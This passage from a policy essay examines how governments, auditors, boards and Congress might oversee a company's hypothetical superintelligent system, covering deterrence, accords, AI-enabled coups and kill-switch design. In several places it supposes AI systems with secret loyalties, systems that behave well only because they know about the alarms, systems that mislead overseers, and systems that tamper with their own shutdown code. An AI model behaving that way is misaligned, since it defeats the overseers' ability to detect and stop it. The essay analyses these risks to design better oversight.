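Suppose a government puts the loss at 100 and its probability at 20%, and thinks an attack would halve that probability. Attacking would then reduce its expected loss by 10. A cyberattack with an expected downside of 5 makes sense, but a missile strike with an expected downside of 40 does not. If the same government believes its survival is at stake and puts the loss at 1,000, attacking would reduce its expected loss by 100, and even the missile strike looks rational. These numbers are invented to illustrate how much the decision depends on what leaders believe the system could do.

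*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a mathematical model to compare a nuclear standoff with a race to AGI. In a nuclear standoff, a country that waits will probably survive, so the more destructive a war would be, the less reason anyone has to strike first. The AGI race lacks this safeguard because a country that holds back is still exposed to a catastrophe that its rival causes. In the model, expecting a worse catastrophe therefore does not make a country more reluctant to deploy its own system.

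### What the critics doubt

A rival would have trouble estimating *p*, because it can't easily see how far a project has got. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter just as much. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its cheap R1 model in January 2025, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. Poor information could lead a government to attack a harmless cloud computing project or to miss a real breakthrough. A government that expects to be attacked by mistake might also be tempted to strike first.

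Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They think the threat of sabotage would at least give governments leverage to demand inspections. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis argues that this is circular, because a government needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat but gets them only if the threat has already worked.

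Abecassis also expects sabotage to delay a project rather than stop it. Developers monitor training closely and can restore an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis had seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects but never halted AI development. Hendrycks and Khoja focus more on physical weaknesses. The most advanced projects need data centres that are too large and hot to hide easily underground, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile.

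A real attack has since supported part of their case. In March 2026 Iranian drones or missiles hit three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, forcing them offline and disrupting banking and payments. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that these were believed to be the first deliberate air strikes on data centres in a conflict. But Iran was already at war and the targets were nearby, whereas China would have to strike the territory of a nuclear power in peacetime. In the test case, the system would also already exist, and a surviving copy of the weights would be enough to restart it.

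The two sides also disagree about where the red line should be. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing it at "intelligence recursion", in which a large number of AI systems develop the next generation without human help. Abecassis objects that a company can approach this point gradually, so that no single step seems to justify an attack, and that once it gets there a rival may have very little time left. Hendrycks and Khoja expect recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence. They also think vague threats can work. For example, nobody knows exactly how bad a cyberattack on the American power grid would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and no country has tested the limit.

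Even a vague threat has to reach the people it is meant to deter. The company in the test case may have crossed this red line weeks ago, depending on how much of the design work its staff still do. Beijing would have sent its warnings to Washington, which had no reason to pass them to the company.

Even a clear threat of sabotage might not deter a country. Hendrycks and Khoja quote RAND's Iskander Rehman and colleagues, who argue that a country that halts its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still force the country to spend heavily on defences, which would slow it down and reveal its intentions.

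The most serious worry is escalation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes alone. Hendrycks and Khoja think states would be tempted to attack anyway, and that an agreed ladder of responses is safer than improvising. They suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leading models.

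James Fearon, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks all this overstates the loss from coming second. He argues that even AGI could not reliably find every submarine and mobile launcher, so a nuclear power would keep its deterrent. He may well be right, but as Mueller points out, a mistaken fear could still start a war. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over something that looks harmless, but they think the danger would be much greater if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

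Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* estimates a 70% chance that China will expect a sole American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China will attack American AI development seriously enough to delay it by six months, and if it does, a 60% chance that Washington will back down. Together, these figures imply about a 25% chance that all three happen, and a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and Washington refuses to back down, which is the path most likely to end in a major war. These are one researcher's guesses, but a policy with those odds would need very large benefits to be worth adopting.

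MAIM also conflicts with the usual advice on security. Delaney notes that its supporters might want data centres in remote places and less than the strongest cybersecurity, so that rivals can see inside and sabotage a project without killing many people. American officials worried about theft would want the opposite. Frelinger and Mueller would rather make the AI industry resilient, so that an attack achieves little. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. Resilience seems the better choice for the test case because it does not require the company to leave its system exposed.

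### If a Chinese company had built it

The Chinese government would have far more power over a Chinese company in the same position, and officials would probably not need long to find legal authority to enter its offices. A 2017 law requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work, and many large private companies have Communist Party committees. Regulators can also act quickly. Within days of the ride-hailing company Didi selling shares in New York in 2021, they opened a security review and ordered app stores to remove its app.

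Other governments might still learn of the system late. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require some services to pass a security assessment, but exempt companies that develop or use such systems without offering them to the public. A Chinese company that kept its system internal would fall outside the rules, much as the American company does.

The export controls that China proposed on 16 October 2026 have a similar gap. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026), the draft lists 23 technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. It covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026) adds that, until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports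 of the listed technologies in advance. These rules could stop the company from moving its system to a foreign data centre, but keeping it in Hangzhou would not count as an export.

Beijing's view of the danger is harder to predict. In September the Chinese government published version 3.0 of its AI safety framework, which names loss of control as a risk. AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic's researchers warned about. In November an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could produce AI whose goals conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) cites analyst Matt Sheehan's view that no Chinese outlet of such authority had used stronger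 language about existential risk. But the *Qiushi* essay did not call for slowing AI development, and some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy.

Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence, although one of them, Zhipu, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". If officials share the companies' view, they may initially treat a superintelligent system as a valuable industrial asset. They would probably also want to stop the company's founder from becoming a rival to the Party, and could take control of the system within days. If officials then ignored the engineers' warnings, Chinese courts, newspapers and competitors would have little opportunity to object.

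### What allies could do

The June 2026 export controls made no exception for friendly countries, so America's allies learned that they could lose access to American models overnight. A British bank or a German ministry that had built Fable into its work had no say in the decision and no obvious way to appeal it.

Allies can guard against losing access to AI models by using several suppliers or running models on their own computers, though many of the strongest downloadable models are Chinese, which creates a different security problem. Neither precaution would help much in the test case, because allies don't have access to the system in the first place. They would want to know whether the system was safe, and Washington might not tell them.

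Among allied bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute is best placed to find out. Its staff already test leading American models and could give an assessment independent of the Pentagon and the company. However, it works by agreement with developers, and neither it nor Germany's newer AI security institute can compel an American company to give access to an internal system. Washington could also stop the company from cooperating. By the reasoning of the June letter, letting a British examiner use the system would be an export that needed a licence.

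The European Union has stronger powers over models that companies sell there. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents, examine a model through its interface or source code, and order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a model that seems to pose a serious risk across the EU. These powers would matter a great deal when the company tried to release its system in Europe. Before then, the Commission could question the company about its older models and might learn something useful, but it could not recall a system that had not been released there.

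### Agreements between governments

Several researchers think the United States and China have more reason to cooperate than talk of a race suggests. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) calls their position a trust dilemma, in which both sides prefer mutual restraint and race only because they expect the other to. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country, racing is worth 4 whatever the other does, and holding back while the other races is worth nothing. Each should then hold back if it thinks the other is more than 40% likely to do the same, and even imperfect inspections could provide that much confidence.

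*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that can race or pause. When one is ahead, it may pause from a position of strength, while the other is tempted to cut corners to catch up. In the test case, the United States would be in a position to pause, but China would want proof that the company had stopped using its system. According to AI Frontiers, a superintelligence project would stand out because of its computers, electricity use and staff. That seems too optimistic here, since the system runs in ordinary commercial data centres. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, add that military and civilian AI are often almost identical, so inspectors would see secrets that neither country wants to share. They propose that leading states and companies agree on standards that make military systems recognisable.

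Diplomacy between the United States and China has been erratic. The Star published *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* on 2 October 2026. But on 20 November, the day after meeting President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Trump said they had agreed on "some joint guardrails". According to jacquesthibs, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions, while China's short account of the meeting added little detail.

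In an interview with Zhang (2026), *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？*, Nicolas Miailhe, a co-founder of AI Safety Connect, suggested that the two countries set shared limits on loss of control and malicious use, starting with ways to detect and respond to safety incidents. An emergency channel for such incidents would be very useful in the test case, but only after the company had told Washington what to report.

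Broader agreements are weaker still. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) reports that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026). That would be quick for a UN negotiation, but the company in the test case was designing its system's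 successors within weeks of finishing it.

Others want to prevent such systems altogether. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urges governments to act before another warning shot. Abecassis recommends drawing red lines much earlier than MAIM does, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, where other countries can check compliance. Researchers at his institute later drafted a treaty against the premature creation of superintelligence, which would ban very large training runs and put most AI chips in monitored facilities. Such a treaty would delay many benefits of advanced AI, and countries would have to join while the danger still seemed theoretical to many voters.

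If governments signed the treaty only after discovering the system, it would be too late to prevent that system, but the treaty could still stop its successors and foreign copies. China's government would presumably demand that the existing system be switched off too. An American president could promise this, but no current law clearly lets the president order it, so Congress would probably have to pass one before the president could be sure of keeping the promise.

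## Who would oversee the firm and the government?

A law that let the president switch off a superintelligent system would also give the president some control over who could keep using it. The company's executives might use the system to break into competitors' computers or influence the officials who supervise them. Government officials who took charge of it might use it to spy on opponents or rig an election. Rules that restrained only the company or only the government could make the other more powerful.

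The company and the government would check each other to some extent, because the company can sue and officials can investigate. But they might find it easier to make a deal, as Anthropic and the Commerce Department did in June 2026 on terms that remain partly secret. If the company in the test case offered officials exclusive use of its system in return for light supervision, both would have a reason to keep everyone else out.

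### What six companies promised

President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. The accord set no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some when they met the White House's AI task force on 3 December. The deadlines below come from *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), which lists SpaceX in place of xAI.

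| Layer | What the company should do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking other systems | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December |
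| Outside auditor | Independently assess whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December; no date for finishing the work |
| Board committee | Receive reports from the other three layers and make sure the company fixes problems | Aim to meet by 31 January |

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and expects the companies to police themselves. The promise about the board is weak even as a moral commitment. Each company "will aim to have" its committee meet by the deadline, according to the White House statement quoted by The Jerusalem Post, so a company whose committee never met could still say it had tried.

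### What an auditor could find

If the company in the test case signed the accord and gave its auditor full access, the auditor could probably find out within a few weeks which networks the system can reach, whether anyone reads the alerts it sets off, and whether staff have ever practised shutting it down. The auditor could also search the usage records for unapproved work, such as an executive asking the system for ways to get into a competitor's network.

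An auditor might discover a system that the company left off its list of models. If the listed models accounted for only 70% of the computing time the company paid for, the auditor could ask what used the rest. However, the company hires the auditor and could limit the contract to products it has released.

Under the accord, the auditor judges the company's controls, which is easier than judging the system. Every alarm could work properly while the system behaved well only because it had information about them. The auditor might then give a clean report on the controls, and directors could mistake it for evidence that the system was safe.

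If the auditor found something alarming, it would tell the board committee, but the accord does not require it to tell the government. Financial auditors have a stronger duty. When the auditor of a listed American company finds serious illegality that the board will not fix, securities law requires the company or the auditor to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission. Congress could adopt a similar rule for AI, but the rule would have to cover more than illegal conduct.

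Financial auditing also shows the danger of letting a company choose and pay its own examiner. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million, about half of it for consulting. Andersen approved accounts that hid huge debts, and Enron collapsed the next year. An AI auditor that hoped to keep a client worth over a trillion dollars would face similar pressure.

### Are voluntary commitments enough?

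Voluntary commitments can at least come quickly. The companies signed the accord ten weeks after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared House committees, but none had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On the day of the signing, Everett and Gold reported that senators might not even manage to introduce a joint bill before the election (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

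The accord also covers training, so it could apply to a model that the company never plans to release. Executive Order 14409's reviews would probably not cover such a model. A public promise can also have some legal effect, because the Federal Trade Commission can punish companies for deceiving consumers, and investors could sue if a company misled them about its safeguards. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the task force that agreed the deadlines. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord "a start", according to Basu, and its text allows for later laws.

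The case against relying on the accord is that a company has the most to gain from breaking its promises when they matter most. It gives up far less by hiring an auditor than by pausing a superintelligent system while rivals catch up. Outsiders would also have trouble detecting a breach, because the company sets its own minimum standards and the reports go to its own board. Developers outside the six have promised nothing under the accord, and the company in the test case could be one of them.

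A weak accord could also make a stronger law less likely if politicians treat the problem as solved. Trump's adviser David Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety. The accord is still useful, mainly because it gives outsiders some reason to look inside companies before a release. But depending on it in the test case would be unwise.

### The charge of licensing without Congress

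The accord leaves companies to supervise themselves, but critics accuse the administration of taking too much control over their releases. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an August 2026 paper from the progressive think tank Center for American Progress, argues that officials are in effect licensing models, because they set the standards a model must meet, influence who gets it early and decide when the company may release it to the public. Companies go along because they saw what happened to Anthropic in June. Congress never authorised such a system, and Executive Order 14409 expressly disclaimed one.

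The center worries most about abuse. For example, it says officials could secretly give the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election and refuse the Democrats. A president could also delay one company's model while approving a competitor's in which his family had invested, or demand changes to a model's output about politics. These examples are hypothetical, but the center points to the administration's long feud with Anthropic and efforts to punish critics.

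The administration's defenders can reply that the danger was real and that officials used the tools they had. No law specified how to handle a model like Mythos, and Congress could have taken years to pass one. The export controls were also brief. The center itself accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

That defence works better for the first days of the crisis than for what followed. By August, officials had had two months to write rules, but they kept the finished framework secret. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish it in September. Officials had good reason to hide the questions in their hacking benchmark, since developers could train models to pass it, but much less reason to hide the procedure. A company that cannot keep a copy of the rules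 will struggle to show that officials broke them.

The center wants Congress to consider giving the president a clear, temporary power to restrict a dangerous model. Any restriction would have to be disclosed publicly and could be challenged in court, and Congress might be able to override it. However, the president could veto the override, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot cancel an executive decision without passing a measure that goes to the president for signature. A better safeguard might be a restriction that expired after, say, 30 days unless Congress or a judge extended it.

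In the test case, where the company plans no release, informal licensing could have all the drawbacks of unchecked executive power while giving officials little control over the most dangerous system.

### Coups that need fewer people

People who seize or abuse power normally need many others to help them. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this check. If AI did the work of soldiers, analysts and officials, whoever commanded it would no longer need to persuade them. They identify three ways in which AI would make a coup easier:

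- **Singular loyalty.** Leaders could replace human staff with AI systems that obey only them.
- **Secret loyalty.** People who build AI could train it to serve them while appearing to serve everyone else. A military system might pass every security test and later help them take power.
- **Exclusive access.** A small group could be the only people able to use superhuman abilities in hacking, persuasion, strategy or weapons design.

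In the test case, exclusive access already exists because a few executives control who can use the system. If officials took it over, a few of them would have that control instead. Secret loyalty is also possible, and it is more worrying because the system works on its successors, so someone who corrupted one model might be able to use it to corrupt the next. Replacing most government staff with AI would take much longer, since agencies would first have to adopt the system widely.

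No one has carried out such a coup, so the argument rests on reasoning about how power works. A sceptic could point out that the United States has more than a million active-duty troops, and a system in a data centre cannot replace them. Hacked accounts and forged orders might confuse soldiers for a while, but they would probably not make millions of people accept a new ruler. The gradual route seems more plausible. An elected leader could use AI to monitor rivals, draft aggressive legal arguments and run agencies with fewer people who might resign or leak, all while appearing to follow the law.

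The three researchers propose that AI projects write and enforce rules against misuse, search their models for secret loyalties, and share their best systems with several groups. They also propose that governments set principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. Buying from several suppliers would not help if only one company had a superintelligent system. Searching for secret loyalties may be almost as hard as finding out whether the system is deceptive, because a well-hidden loyalty would show up only in rare situations.

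Sharing the system would create more opportunities for theft. One compromise would be to give Congress, the courts and an outside laboratory supervised access without the weights. Congressional staff could then ask the system to look for flaws in the executive's plans. They would still need to check its answers, since a disloyal system could mislead them too.

### Five possible overseers

No existing overseer could watch both the company and the government closely and stop either of them quickly. The entries below are judgements about the test case under current law.

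| Overseer | Access | Expertise | Speed | Power to stop the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional intelligence committees | Good for intelligence agencies; limited for the company without a subpoena | Cleared staff, but few AI specialists | Days for a briefing, months or years for a disputed subpoena | None directly; Congress can change the law or cut funds |
| Courts | Mostly what the parties submit | Low, though judges can appoint experts | Days to months | Strong, but only if someone brings a case with a sound legal basis |
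| Inspectors general | Good inside their own agencies; poor inside the company | Strong on misconduct, mixed on AI | Usually months | None; they investigate and report |
| Independent auditors | Whatever the contract allows | Potentially the best outside the company | Weeks | None |
| The company's board | Potentially complete | Depends on the directors and their advisers | Hours | Strong inside the company, none over a government copy |

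The intelligence committees have a major advantage because the president must by law keep them "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including secret ones. But officials who handled the system mainly through the Commerce Department could claim that their work was not an intelligence activity. Subpoenas can be slow even when Congress has a strong claim. House Democrats subpoenaed the former White House counsel Don McGahn in April 2019 and did not hear his testimony until June 2021.

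Inspectors general examine their own agencies for waste and abuse, so they would be more useful against officials than against the company. Their independence is limited. Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in January 2025, and a judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them. When intelligence staff file an urgent complaint, the intelligence community's inspector general normally sends it, if credible, to the Director of National Intelligence, who has seven days to forward it to Congress. In 2019 the acting director held back a complaint about Trump for about a month. The current director, Jay Clayton, also leads the AI task force, so he might have to forward a complaint about his own decisions.

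The board could act fastest if its directors knew what was happening and were willing to overrule the chief executive. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, but most of the staff threatened to leave and he was back within five days. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes and could replace directors who opposed him. Directors of most companies also have a legal duty to shareholders, who might lose a lot of money if the company paused its best system.

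Courts could restrain both the company and the government, but a judge would learn little about the system without experts, and might never hear of it if the company and officials had made a deal. Linking the overseers would help more than strengthening any one of them. An auditor could have a duty to warn both the board and the intelligence committees, and Congress could let the committees ask a judge for a temporary halt. The auditor would need to answer to someone other than the company, which is also the aim of the Federation of American Scientists' proposal for federally funded assessors.

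### The bills before Congress

Congress has two sets of proposals that could fill some of these gaps. The Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, or FRONTIER Act, was introduced in the House as a bipartisan bill on 23 July 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes requirements for outside audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that vary by the developer's size. After the Hugging Face attack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026). Such rules could be very useful in the test case if they covered systems that companies use only internally.

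Proposals became much stronger after the midterm elections. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a revised FRONTIER Act from Representative Lori Trahan with two newer proposals, the SAFE AI Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act goes furthest, requiring approval before a company releases an advanced model. This requirement would give licensing the legal basis it now lacks, but would not cover a system that a company uses only internally.

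The AI Kill Switch Act would deal with the existing system more directly. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on the same day as the original FRONTIER Act. According to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence.

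Under the bill described in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), a company without a working kill switch could pay up to $2 million a day, and one that disobeyed a shutdown order could pay up to $20 million a day. A full year of disobedience would therefore cost at most $7.3 billion, about 0.5% of the $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking in September, so a company that expected to dominate the world economy might choose to pay. The threat of prison would probably deter its executives more.

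The bill's definition of loss of control could also cause problems. Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, reports that the bill defines the term as a model carrying out a risky action its developer did not intend. The Hugging Face attack would fit that definition well. The test case might not, because officials would only suspect that the system might misbehave, and a system that attacked a rival on its owner's orders would be doing what its developer intended. The bill also covers other emergencies, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would have to write rules on which companies, models and incidents count. Without those rules, a company could dispute whether an order applied to it.

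Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bills that do not pass before the current Congress ends in early January. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Bracy (2026) notes in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* that their committee chairs will have subpoena power. They could use it to demand the secret review framework or the full terms of Anthropic's June deal.

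Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects a law stronger than the original FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027, possibly with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models. The day after the election, Hashim thought Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats, which would leave them needing four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. But Revell (2026), in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, points out that Trump could veto the law. Overriding him would take at least 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives if everyone voted.

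Trump might sign a bill anyway, especially if the AI companies stopped opposing it. The White House may also offer its own proposals. Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force has asked the president's science advisers to evaluate AI risks, including "model control and accountability". Some federal law on frontier models now looks more likely than it did in the summer, but a law that both covers internal systems and limits the president's powers is much less certain.

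### Who should hold the switch?

The AI Kill Switch Act would conflict with what the military wants from its suppliers. The bill would require developers to be able to shut their systems down, while under Trump's memorandum NSPM-11, agencies must make sure no company can disable AI that the military depends on. Both requirements are reasonable, since engineers need a way to stop a model they discover is deceiving people, and a commander in a war cannot have a company switch off a targeting system because its executives dislike the war.

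Complying with the new law could lead the Pentagon to exclude a company. The D.C. Circuit let the Pentagon treat Anthropic as a supply chain risk even though the company said it had no such switch, and a company that kept one would give the Pentagon an even stronger argument. A statute outranks a presidential memorandum, so Congress could resolve the conflict by saying whether the duty covers military copies. If Congress left the question to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the agency might well exempt those copies, because it does not run security for classified military networks.

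The company could control the off switch in its own data centres, and the government could control the one for military copies. The law could require officials to suspend a military copy within hours of a serious warning from the company, unless a named senior official refused in writing and told the intelligence committees. This would prevent anyone at the company from turning off a weapon and stop officials from quietly ignoring a warning.

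The company and the government could also each hold a switch that shuts down the system. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each has a 20% chance of failing to act in a real emergency and a 2% chance per year of shutting the system down by mistake, and that their errors are independent. The risks then differ greatly depending on whether either can shut the system down alone or both must agree.

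| Rule | Chance that the system keeps running in an emergency | Chance of a mistaken shutdown in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Either can stop it alone | 4% | About 4% |
| Both must agree | 36% | 0.04% |

A military unit in combat would probably prefer the rule that both sides must agree to stop a system. For the system in the test case, letting either side stop it alone is much safer, because losing a few days of work would matter far less than failing to stop a system that was escaping control.

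A shutdown switch also has to work even if the system interferes with it. In the test case, the system writes much of the company's software, which might include its own shutdown code. Engineers would need a way to cut the power and network connections by hand, and they should test it in advance.
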